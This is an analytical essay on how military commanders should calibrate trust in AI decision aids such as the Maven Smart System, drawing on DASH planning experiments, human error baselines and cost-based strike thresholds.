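# Trust between commanders and AI decision aids: acceptable error, transparency and training

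## What AI decision aids do for commanders, and what calibrated trust means

An AI decision aid is software that gives a military commander or staff an identification, a forecast, a ranking or a plan, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces have used computerised aids for decades, most of them built on fixed rules, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer aids learn from large amounts of data, and it is often hard for an officer to check how they reached an output. Research on trust in these aids concerns when an officer has good reason to act on their outputs despite this difficulty.

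Suppose a fires officer, who directs artillery and missiles, is watching drone video of a truck parked under trees. The software has drawn a box around the truck, labelled it a rocket launcher and given the label a confidence score of 80%, its estimate of the probability that the label is right. The truck may drive off in a few minutes. If she waits, a launcher could fire on friendly troops, but if she approves a strike and it is a farm truck, she could kill civilians. The score is not enough for her to decide, so she would want to know how often labels with that score have been right, whether that record holds for trucks under trees, and what the label leaves out.

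A correct label can leave out information a commander needs. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US special forces raid in Syria on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. While most American surveillance was watching the compound, software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to surveillance imagery, detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, who lost an arm, says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software was apparently correct in detecting a vehicle, but that detection could not establish whether the men inside were enemy fighters.

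### Identifications, summaries, forecasts and plans

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts decision aids into those that describe, predict and prescribe. Description includes both identifying objects and summarising a situation, which are worth treating separately because they fail in different ways.

When an AI decision aid identifies a truck as a launcher, a second sensor, a patrol or an inspection of the wreck can in principle show whether the identification is right or wrong. For this kind of output, Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, accepts the usual standard of trust, which is to test the software, count its errors and retrain it if there are too many.

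Summaries are harder to grade. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, has a tool that summarizes the previous 24 hours for its commander in about 15 seconds, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, which relays one official's interview with another outlet. Testers could check every sentence of such a summary against the records behind it, but they would still have to judge whether it left out something the commander needed to know.

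How reliable a forecast can be depends heavily on its subject. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws, such as where a missile in flight will land, from predictions about what people will do. Part of the uncertainty about what an enemy will do remains however good the software is. Staff can still check forecasts against events, so Pfaff seems too sweeping in grouping predictions with plans as outputs whose truth nobody can know in advance. If a column is forecast to reach a bridge by dawn, staff can check at dawn whether it did, and from a record of many such forecasts they could count how often those given a 70% probability came true. Such a record would be hard to build because it needs many forecasts made under similar conditions and, as CSET points out, data about combat are scarce.

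The last kind of output is a course of action, a proposed plan for reaching the commander's goal, which usually can't be judged simply as right or wrong. Pfaff observes that a plan that fails may still have been the best one available, and a plan that succeeds may have rested on a spurious correlation. The commander sees only how the chosen plan turned out, not how the others would have. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who call a problem with a correct answer a puzzle and a problem without one a mystery. More data and computing power help with puzzles. Some parts of a plan are puzzles, such as whether the trucks have enough fuel for the route, but whether the whole plan is wise is a mystery.

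Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, draw on research on trust to identify a similar limit. We can judge whether someone's trust matches an aid's real merit only if we can tell which outputs were correct. In their example, software recommends the left-hand path to a hiker because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees, and when a storm breaks the hiker slips and injures his head. The advice was correct, but only for too narrow a question. Benk and Sokol also consider the reply that researchers only need a better formal theory of reliance. They answer that the existing theory assumes everyone already knows the goals, the options and what counts as the best choice, which a commander weighing plans usually does not know.

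For such cases, Pfaff proposes that commanders instead assess "fit", meaning whether the people and the software together represent the situation accurately, explain it plausibly and revise their view as it changes. This is sensible advice for a staff already using an aid, but it is less helpful to an officer who has to approve or refuse one, because Pfaff does not specify in the commentary what level of fit is sufficient. Error rates remain the strongest basis for trust where they apply, and they apply best to identification.

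### The Maven Smart System

The most prominent American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The US government owns it and the software company Palantir develops it. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a licence of October 2026 opened the system to every Marine Corps command, and that about 5,500 Marines had used it in one month that summer. It also reports that defence officials say the system played a large part in targeting during the war with Iran.

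The Maven Smart System takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts 179 data sources in US Central Command's version in 2024. Computer-vision models, which find and classify objects in images, place a yellow box around each possible target. Blue boxes mark areas that forces may not strike, as Nadibaidze and colleagues describe. An analyst reviews the label. A user can then select a target and compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach, which the software ranks by constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. Once a person approves, the software can send the target data and the fire order to an artillery unit. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) highlights this last step because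 it spares soldiers from retyping the information.

So one screen shows different kinds of output. The yellow box is an identification that someone can check. The weapon ranking combines checkable facts, such as flying time, with a judgement about which facts should matter most.

Accounts differ on how far the system also proposes plans. Since 2024 Palantir has supplied it with Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Defense One (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps other modules work together and does not recommend targets. CSIS cites a former chief technology officer of Maven who said that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. The two accounts are compatible, since a model may help to draft a plan without naming a target. But nobody can count the errors a model makes when it helps to interpret intent or develop plans.

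In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. She writes that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, performed as well as the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". This comparison has done more than any other to make the system's reputation. Her study is based on interviews and one development exercise that her team attended in June 2023. Later accounts disagree about when the small cell matched the 2003 cell. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give 2022, while CSIS gives the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

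The comparison covers staffing and pace, and includes no figure for how many targets either cell identified correctly. It also compares an exercise, where soldiers fire at practice targets, with a war. The wording leaves it unclear whether the two numbers count the same thing, since one is the 20 people in a cell and the other is the 2,000 people from whom a cell benefitted. The saving in labour may still be real, but the figure is not evidence that the system is accurate.

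Speed still affects accuracy, because it determines how long a person has to look. Probasco reports that army leaders hope for 1,000 decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. If a cell of 20 shared them equally, each person would make 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. CSIS asserts that the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its supporting numbers again measure productivity. At least one official has made a claim about accuracy. Nadibaidze and colleagues record that the director of the agency that ran Maven's computer vision said in 2024 that its models equal or exceed human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Testing that claim requires the human error rate on the same images.

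### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that something or someone will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. The table gives working definitions of the main terms.

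| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A person's belief that the aid will perform well in a given situation | A fires officer expects launcher labels to be right in open desert |
| Reliance | Acting on the aid's advice | She approves a strike because of the label |
| Calibrated trust | Trust that rises and falls with the aid's actual reliability on the task and in the conditions at hand | She accepts labels in clear air and asks for a second sensor in dust |
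| Automation bias: following wrong advice | Acting on a wrong output from a machine | He approves a strike on a "launcher" although the video shows hay on the truck |
| Automation bias: missing what the machine missed | Overlooking something because the machine did not flag it | An analyst scrolls past a visible launcher because it has no box around it |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting a machine's advice although the evidence shows it deserves to be followed | After one false alarm, a battery commander ignores labels that have proved more accurate than his own analysts |

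Trust and reliance often go together, but Lee and See distinguish them because other things also affect whether people use an aid. An operator may trust an aid but not use it because switching it on takes longer than doing the job by hand. The fires officer, with only a few minutes to decide, may doubt the label but follow it because she has no time to find anything better. In both cases, a questionnaire about trust would be a poor guide to whether the person relies on the aid.

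Lee and See describe these failures with two terms from a 1997 article by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Misuse is relying on automation when that reliance isn't warranted, and disuse is rejecting automation's capabilities. Their examples are civilian. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Automation bias is a form of misuse, and *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* credits the idea to the same 1997 article. Algorithm aversion is similar to disuse but narrower, because the term applies only when there is evidence that the advice was worth following.

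A strike on a farm truck that an aid misidentified may lead to an investigation, but an officer's dismissal of a correct warning may leave no record unless someone logged the advice along with the decision.

### Two things called calibration

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the aid's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Engineers also call confidence scores calibrated, but they mean a property of the software alone. A score of 80% is calibrated if outputs with that score are right about 80% of the time. Testers could check this by collecting 1,000 labels scored 80%, establishing what each vehicle really was, and seeing whether about 800 labels were right.

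That result doesn't show how officers use the score. An officer who treats every yellow box as certain will accept all 1,000 labels, including the 200 wrong ones, so her trust is badly calibrated even though the score is well calibrated. An officer's trust can also be calibrated when the aid's score is not. For example, an aid might attach 95% to labels that are right only 70% of the time, but an officer might have learned from long use to read its "95%" as "about seven in ten".

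A score can be right on average but wrong for particular conditions. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 images came from clear air and 200 from blowing dust, and the labels were right 90% of the time in clear air and 40% in dust. Then 720 labels from clear air and 80 from dust were correct, or 800 in all, so the score of 80% passes the test. But that score is too low in clear air, and an officer looking through dust still sees 80% on her screen when only 40% of the labels are right.

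Lee and See name two qualities that a commander's trust needs. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts the aid almost as much at 40% as at 90% has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function or to the whole aid. Soldiers can learn to make these distinctions. Probasco recounts that users of the Maven Smart System noticed its performance drop as the weather shifted, and worked with the developers to improve it.

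There is no equivalent test for a proposed plan, because nobody can gather 1,000 plans that the software rated "80%" and count how many were right. The number may still reflect something, such as the share of simulated battles that the plan won, but the officer then has to ask how closely the simulation resembles the war.

### The commander and the operator

In a large headquarters, the officer who decides is often not the person looking at the screen. Defense One describes a process in which a commander asks for targeting options and intelligence staff then work on satellite imagery. The operator sees the box, the image and the dust, while the commander may see a line in a briefing that reads "launcher, confirmed". Probasco explains that the Maven Smart System also adapts its display to each user's role and security clearance.

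Labels described as "confirmed" may have been checked carefully or barely at all. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 labels were wrong. If analysts look at each image afresh and catch half of the errors, 100 wrong labels reach the commander, but if they approve the labels without checking, all 200 do. The briefing could read the same in both cases, and in the second the commander would believe that two independent checks had agreed when there had been only one.

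Some insiders would call this picture out of date. According to Hvylya, Joe O'Callaghan, who led the 18th Airborne Corps' work on Maven and later directed AI at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told an interviewer that "every commander is using the AI". He added that some may deny it, but the AI is what they are looking at on the screen. He is well placed to know, though he also has a stake in the system's success. But a commander with a screen does not necessarily see what the operator sees. Transportation Command's commander, for example, gets a summary of the day, several steps removed from the underlying images and reports.

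Operators and commanders also learn about the aid in different ways. An operator who works with it every day sees it succeed and fail. A commander who has rarely used it relies mostly on confidence in the staff officer giving the briefing and on reputation and gossip, which Lee and See include among the things that shape people's beliefs about automation. A survey of operators could therefore find well-calibrated trust in a headquarters whose commander believes all of the aid's labels or none of them.

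## Measuring human error on the same task

To judge whether a commander trusts an aid too much or too little, we need to compare the aid's error rate with a human baseline, which is the error rate of trained people on the same cases, with the same information and time. An aid that mislabels one vehicle in ten is better than trained analysts if they mislabel two in ten of the same vehicles, but worse if they mislabel one in a hundred.

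### How to build a human baseline

Suppose a headquarters wants a baseline for how often analysts make errors when looking for rocket launchers in drone video. Testers first collect, say, 200 clips of vehicles, 40 of which show launchers, with as much dust, shadow and tree cover as analysts usually face. They need to know what each vehicle was before anyone looks at the clips. The safest way is to film vehicles they parked themselves, since a senior analyst's labels may contain the same errors they want to count.

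Testers should use analysts who do the job now and give them their usual screens, maps and second video feeds. Without those, the analysts will make more errors than they do at work, and the software will look better than it is. The analysts should also get only as much time as they would in operations. If that is 72 seconds per decision, as army leaders' hopes for Maven imply, a baseline from analysts who had ten minutes per clip would be of little use. Testers should also allow the answer "can't tell", because an analyst who would ask for another sensor has not made the same mistake as one who would approve a strike.

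Finally, testers record misses and false alarms separately. The invented results below show why.

| | Launchers missed (of 40) | Other vehicles called launchers (of 160) | All errors (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 8 (20%) | 6 (3.75%) | 14 (7%) |
| Aid | 2 (5%) | 12 (7.5%) | 14 (7%) |

The aid and the analysts both have an error rate of 7%. But the aid finds six launchers that the analysts miss, and it mistakes twice as many harmless vehicles for launchers as they do. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on the error limit for each kind of mistake.

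Testers can also measure each person individually. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people from the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Five practice trials, with clear pictures and no time pressure, gave each person a baseline, but with only five trials, one lucky guess moves the score by 20 percentage points. Participants then gave their own answer in each of ten test scenarios before they saw any advice. Those ten answers make a better baseline because they concern the same images as the advice.

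Testers cannot set a correct answer for a plan in advance, so assessors have to judge its quality. The assessors should not know which plans came from software. Testers should first put all the plans into the same format, because a neat layout or a long list of options would reveal the source. Two assessors should grade each plan independently. If they often disagree, the grades reflect their tastes as much as the quality of the plans.

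### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and software on planning problems in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each round, software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight.

The third round, DASH 3, took place in September 2025. Six companies and one Air Force software team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to the official release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, which calls the results initial, people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97%. In other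 words, about half of the human plans failed, against 3% of the best tool's. (The speed figures are loose. The release also has the software working "up to 90% faster", which would turn 19 minutes into about two.)

This compares the best tool's 97% with 48% for people in general. The highest of several scores also tends to be inflated by luck. Suppose seven tools all produce valid plans 90% of the time, and assessors grade 30 plans from each. The chance that at least one tool gets 29 or 30 right, scoring about 97% or better, is about three in four. Luck on this scale cannot explain a gap of 49 points, and the Air Force may reasonably want to compare its people with the best tool it could buy. But it should test that tool again on new problems before quoting its score.

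Col. John Ohlund, whose team led the experiment, added several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under time pressure and gave them problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved other domains, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their everyday networks and data, so the experiment did not test them with their present tools.

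In the experiment's defense, war also puts people under pressure in front of unfamiliar problems, and the scenario was new to the software too. Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and tables of missile statistics. Ohlund said that people often forgot or misremembered it when they had to decide, while the best tools retained everything. DASH 3 is decent evidence for that advantage. However, the company behind the 97% tool had first adjusted every spreadsheet in the briefing and translated the narrative text so that its software could process them. A fairer test would also give the operators a briefing prepared for their use and add a second baseline from specialists on their own networks. If those specialists produced valid plans 90% of the time, the 48% would mostly reflect unfamiliarity.

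We also do not know who judged the plans. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated them, but does not name the assessors or say whether they knew which plans came from software. In MASH, a follow-on experiment in May 2026 that combined tools from all three DASH rounds, the operators also served as "expert evaluators" while the developers sat directly behind them, according to the official account *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026). This arrangement helps developers improve their software but makes the grading less reliable. If the DASH 3 assessors worked the same way, they may have judged some plans too leniently.

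The grade is also crude. A plan that wastes fuel and one that sends a crew into enemy air defences each count as one failure, so the percentages do not show whose failures were worse.

### What the earlier rounds found

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first round, held in April 2025. Battle managers had to identify which actions were possible, permissible and desirable against something they had detected. They ran one scenario with their existing tools, then similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. With the software, the average decision took a seventh of the time, and the tools generated three times as many valid solutions. The colonel in charge said the machines' errors were "on par with human error" but gave no rate for either. Because the unaided run came first, some of the improvement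 could be due to practice. The organisers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software by having half the crews start with the software.

DASH 2, in July 2025, involved choosing a weapon for each target. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced 10 plans in about eight seconds while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The errors were subtle; his example was a plan that assigns a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

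Ohlund gave a more favourable account in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, describing the software's error rates as "commensurate with human error". He and Claude may both be right, since people also propose plans that would not work, but nobody can check this without the human error rate. Ohlund gave a rate for only one company, whose recommendations were about 70% valid.

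The number of plans affects what a rate like that means. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of every 300 would be bad, and a battle manager could not find them all in time. But the tools ranked their recommendations, so testers should measure the error rate of the few top-ranked options, which are the ones a busy person will read.

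DASH 3 provided little evidence of whether the developers had fixed errors like the one about cloud, because a tool that still ignored cloud could have scored well. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand, and Ohlund said in the DVIDS release that weather was not a primary focus.

The published viability rates also do not describe an officer working with a tool, although the Air Force says it wants people to make the final decision. Henley's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that DASH 2 compared crews with and without software on speed, quantity and quality, but the accuracy figures in that release are for the software. MASH has not yet provided a rate for officers working with tools. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (July 2026), one captain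 said his team could finish five or six taskings in the time that one used to take, but the article gives no rate of valid plans, and the analysis was still under way when it appeared.

### Human error in identifying vehicles and people

The most useful public comparison of human and software identification comes from Bloomberg, which reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. If these are shares of real tanks, the soldiers missed about 16% and the software about 40%. The figures don't cover false alarms, such as mistaking a farm truck for a tank, which matter most to civilians.

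The machine figures are out of date, because developers have had more than two years to improve the models. An older score also shows that a percentage means little without details of the test. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts the accuracy of Maven's first algorithm at about 80% a week after its combat trials began in December 2017, when it was sorting people, vehicles and types of building in drone video. Bloomberg's 2024 figures are lower because recognising a tank is a different task and the images were probably harder, not because Maven got worse. Differences between images may also reconcile Bloomberg's figures with the official claim, also from 2024, that Maven's models equal or exceed human performance. The human figure should stay accurate for longer, since analysts do not change as quickly as models that are updated every few months, but it also needs to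 be measured again whenever the cameras or the terrain change.

War itself provides much poorer data on human error. After a strike on civilians, investigators may establish that someone mistook a farmer for a fighter. Calculating an error rate also requires the number of times people correctly identified a farmer, which hardly anyone records. Armed forces may also dispute the errors that survivors report, as the US military did after the raid on al-Baghdadi's compound.

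Even when the errors are undisputed, the error rate depends on what we divide them by. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first 30 days there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter. Two errors seem negligible against 41,000 sorties, a rate of about one in 20,000, but alarming against nine attacks. Crews and software made these errors together, so neither rate measures how often people err unaided. A force that wants to know how often its analysts mistake civilians for fighters will have to measure it with staged footage.

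### Why equal averages can hide unequal danger

Suppose an analyst and an aid each mislabel 100 of the same 1,000 vehicles. If the analyst independently checks every label, they can correct all of the aid's errors when the two mislabel different vehicles, but none when they mislabel the same ones. If their errors are unrelated, about 10 of the vehicles they mislabel will be the same. Testers need to record both answers for every vehicle, because the error totals are the same in all three cases.

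People and software tend to fail differently. Stadelmann, in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explains that a model in effect fits a curve through its training examples. It usually does well close to those examples. Far from them it can be badly wrong, but it still gives an answer, typically with confidence. This may be why, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven, Maven's algorithms struggled in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A soldier who knows what a tank is would presumably still recognise the hull. But people tire and forget, and the operators in DASH 3 forgot their briefing. These differences are a good argument for pairing people with software, provided that the person takes a fresh look at the evidence.

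Stadelmann also calculates the chance of error when a system examines many images of one object. With 95% accuracy per image, the chance of at least one error in 30 images is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. The calculation assumes that errors on different images are independent. If a drone circles a truck and the software is wrong on one or two images out of 30, its results on the other images will reveal the mistake. But if the software fails on one kind of truck from every angle, and those trucks make up 5% of the total, its accuracy per image is still 95%. It then gives the same wrong answer for all 30 images of such a truck, and an officer could easily take that consistency as confirmation.

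Every copy of the same version of the software will mislabel a given image in the same way, so an enemy who finds a disguise that fools one headquarters can use it against all the others running that version. Human analysts usually make somewhat different mistakes, so a colleague may catch one.

People share blind spots too, especially if they had the same training. A battle manager at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. Software faults are easier to repair once somebody finds them. Ohlund said a single fix to the algorithm would have raised the figure to more than 90% for the company whose recommendations were about 70% valid. That one fault therefore caused roughly two thirds of the company's invalid recommendations. The fix would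 have applied to every copy of the software, whereas the Air Force would have to retrain its battle managers one by one.

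## Deciding how much error to accept

A human baseline shows whether an aid makes more mistakes than people do, but somebody still has to decide how many mistakes are too many. In the invented test of launcher labels, the aid and the analysts made the same number of errors, but the aid missed fewer launchers and raised more false alarms. An officer therefore cannot decide whether to approve the aid from the total alone. She needs separate limits for misses and false alarms, and writers on the subject disagree about how strict those limits should be.

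### As good as people, or better

One common standard is that an aid is good enough if it errs no more often than the people who would otherwise do the job. Suppose analysts mistake 4% of harmless vehicles for launchers, the software mistakes 3% of them, and both find the same number of real launchers. A headquarters that rejects the software because it sometimes misidentifies harmless vehicles will end up striking more of them. Air Force officers appealed to this standard when they described the DASH tools' errors as on par with human error.

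Michael Santoro, a professor of management, defends the comparison in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van and that soldiers, knowing little else, have to judge each white van by how it moves, when it appears and what it is near. If those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, Santoro argues, developers can in principle build them into a model. He adds that if the situation is too novel for a model with extensive training data, a soldier under stress is unlikely to do better.

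Santoro's argument is more convincing for routine cases than for novel ones. Tanks without turrets, for example, reportedly confused Maven's algorithms but would probably not confuse a soldier. His argument is also about an operator who has no more information than the software, and an officer who can call a patrol or point a second camera at the van has more.

Others want an aid to be clearly better than people in tests, because it may lose more accuracy than they do in war. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes how machine learning can fail in ways that testers cannot anticipate, and how enemies can make training data obsolete by behaving deceptively. An aid that only just matches analysts on test clips may therefore do worse than they do once the enemy starts hiding launchers from it. Requiring half the human rate of false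 alarms, for example, would leave a margin for this. A force can only guess how large the margin should be until it has seen how far accuracy drops between its tests and its operations.

The legal scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany have explored a related double standard. Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the law could set stricter limits on civilian harm for strikes in which a decision aid helped find the target. The two scholars' reason is the number of targets that software can produce, so the limits would apply even to a very accurate aid.

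Whichever standard a force chooses, it should apply that standard to one system and one task at a time. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticisms of one type of military AI often don't transfer to another. A tool that summarises supply reports may be worth having even if a good clerk makes fewer mistakes, because its errors are easy to correct. A tool that labels launchers needs a much tighter limit on errors.

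### From costs to a threshold

To set that limit, we need to say how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the fires officer believes there is a probability *p* that the truck under the trees is a launcher. If she strikes, she is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false strike), where C stands for cost. If she holds fire, the expected cost is *p* × C(miss). Striking has the lower expected cost only when

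*p* > C(false strike) / [C(false strike) + C(miss)]

If a false strike counts nine times as heavily as a miss, the threshold for striking is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. The label on her screen has a score of 80%. If that score is accurate, the expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from striking and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from holding fire, so she should hold fire.

| How bad a false strike is compared with a miss | Probability needed to strike |
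|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 4 times as bad | 80% |
| 9 times as bad | 90% |
| 19 times as bad | 95% |
| 99 times as bad | 99% |

We can also read the table from right to left. An officer who will strike whenever a label reaches 80% is treating a false strike as only four times as bad as a miss, even if she has never thought about it.

The formula works only with the real probability in the current conditions. In the earlier example of blowing dust, labels scored 80% were right only 40% of the time, so entering 80% would badly mislead an officer.

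The simple version also leaves out harm to bystanders, which occurs even if the truck is a launcher. If the expected harm to them counts half as much as a miss, the threshold rises from 90% to 95%. And it ignores the option of looking again. Suppose a second drone could settle what the truck is, but there is a one in four chance that a launcher would escape first. Waiting then has an expected loss of 0.25 × *p*. For a label of 80%, that is only 0.2, far less than the expected loss from striking or from holding fire for good. Striking at once is best only when *p* is above 9 / 9.25, or about 97%.

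With these weights, the analysts do better than the aid in the invented test if every label leads to a strike. Their six false alarms and eight misses total 6 × 9 + 8 = 62, while the aid's twelve false alarms and two misses total 12 × 9 + 2 = 110. The aid would do better only if a miss were worse than a false strike. That could be true for a ship under missile attack with no friendly aircraft nearby, but it is unlikely to be true for trucks on a road that farmers use.

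### Why rare targets need a tighter limit

A threshold of 90% means that no more than one strike in ten should hit the wrong thing. An aid with a 5% error rate may still fail to meet it, depending on the base rate, which is the share of examined objects that really are launchers.

Suppose the aid examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are launchers. It correctly flags 95% of the launchers, or 19, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 objects, or 49. Only 19 of the 68 alerts, or 28%, are right. The table shows how this share changes with the base rate and the false alarm rate.

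| Launchers among 1,000 objects | Other objects wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 200 | 5% | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 19 | 2 | 90% |

For an alert alone to justify a strike, the aid could flag no more than about one in 500 harmless objects. The original aid may still be very useful for searching, since it cuts the number of objects an analyst must examine from 1,000 to 68 and misses only one launcher. If the analyst then checks those 68 independently, and also accepts 95% of launchers and 5% of other objects, about 18 true alerts and two or three false ones remain. About 88% of these alerts are correct, just short of the threshold. If the analyst approves every alert, the share that is correct stays at 28%.

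Testers can easily miss this problem because they often include a much higher proportion of launchers in a test than analysts would see on a road. In the invented test, 40 of the 200 vehicles were launchers, and 38 of the aid's 50 alerts were correct. On a road with 20 launchers per 1,000 vehicles, only about a fifth of its alerts would be correct. Whoever sets an error limit should therefore specify the base rate used to set it.

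### Who should choose the weights

Choosing nine to one, or any other ratio, is a moral and political judgement. In the Modern War Institute article, Santoro argues that a force must make this judgement before the fight, through doctrine, rules of engagement, and legal and political accountability. Soldiers under time pressure would not make it consistently, and an officer whose troops are under fire may value their lives more, and strangers' lives less, than her government would accept. If leaders set the ratio beforehand, citizens and courts can also hold them responsible for it.

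A small change in the threshold for identifying targets can affect thousands of people. Sylvia (2025) points out that a high threshold would reduce the risk of killing civilians by mistake, assuming the systems are accurate, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. In The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, also placed responsibility on people. He said that if Israel's use of AI was going wrong, it was because people had the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. In practice, both could be causes, since a model that performs badly in dust will produce bad labels under any rules.

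One objection to setting the weights in advance is that no single ratio suits every attack. Missing a launcher that is about to fire on a town is much worse than missing one without missiles, and a false strike in a market is worse than one on an empty road. Leaders could largely address this by setting a minimum level of certainty for each type of target and place. A commander could then demand more certainty but never accept less.

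Political leaders may prefer not to put a number on acceptable error. Santoro notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying where or how people should exercise it. But software that turns scores into alerts has a cut-off, and if leaders do not choose it, an engineer or an intelligence officer will.

### What the law requires

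The law of armed conflict sets no acceptable error rate. As the ICRC explains, it requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians and to base decisions on an assessment of information from all available sources. A person must judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and that person and their superiors are responsible for the judgement. In the ICRC's view, someone who judges whether an object is a lawful target solely from one output of a decision aid is unlikely to meet these duties. Human Rights Watch (2024) adds that the laws of war presume people to be civilians, and argues that software reverses this presumption when it scores a whole population for suspicion.

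A good reason not to set a fixed number is that what is feasible differs from one attack to the next. An officer who has a label with 92% confidence and a spare drone overhead should use the drone to check it, even if her force's threshold is 90%. An officer whose unit is already under fire may have no second source to consult.

However, officials deciding whether to install the software, and testers deciding whether it has failed, need more than a duty to judge each attack reasonably. A force can use the error limit to decide whether officers may use the aid for a certain task, while the legal judgement still applies to every attack. An officer could then consider a strike when a label was above the threshold, but she would still have to check anything she had time to check.

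### Accepting imperfect tools because delay costs lives

If a force spends another year improving an aid before using it, its analysts keep making their own mistakes in the meantime, and soldiers or civilians may die because nobody looked at the drone video in time. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that people could need months or years to go through all the data modern sensors collect. They also report that Ukrainian officials credit data analysis from decision aids with helping the army liberate several cities, although nobody can know how those battles would have gone without the software.

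The Pentagon adopted a version of this argument in its AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, declares that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The department wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. It also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memo lists testing and certification among the areas where the department wants to eliminate "blockers", but doesn't make clear whether it wants faster tests or fewer of them.

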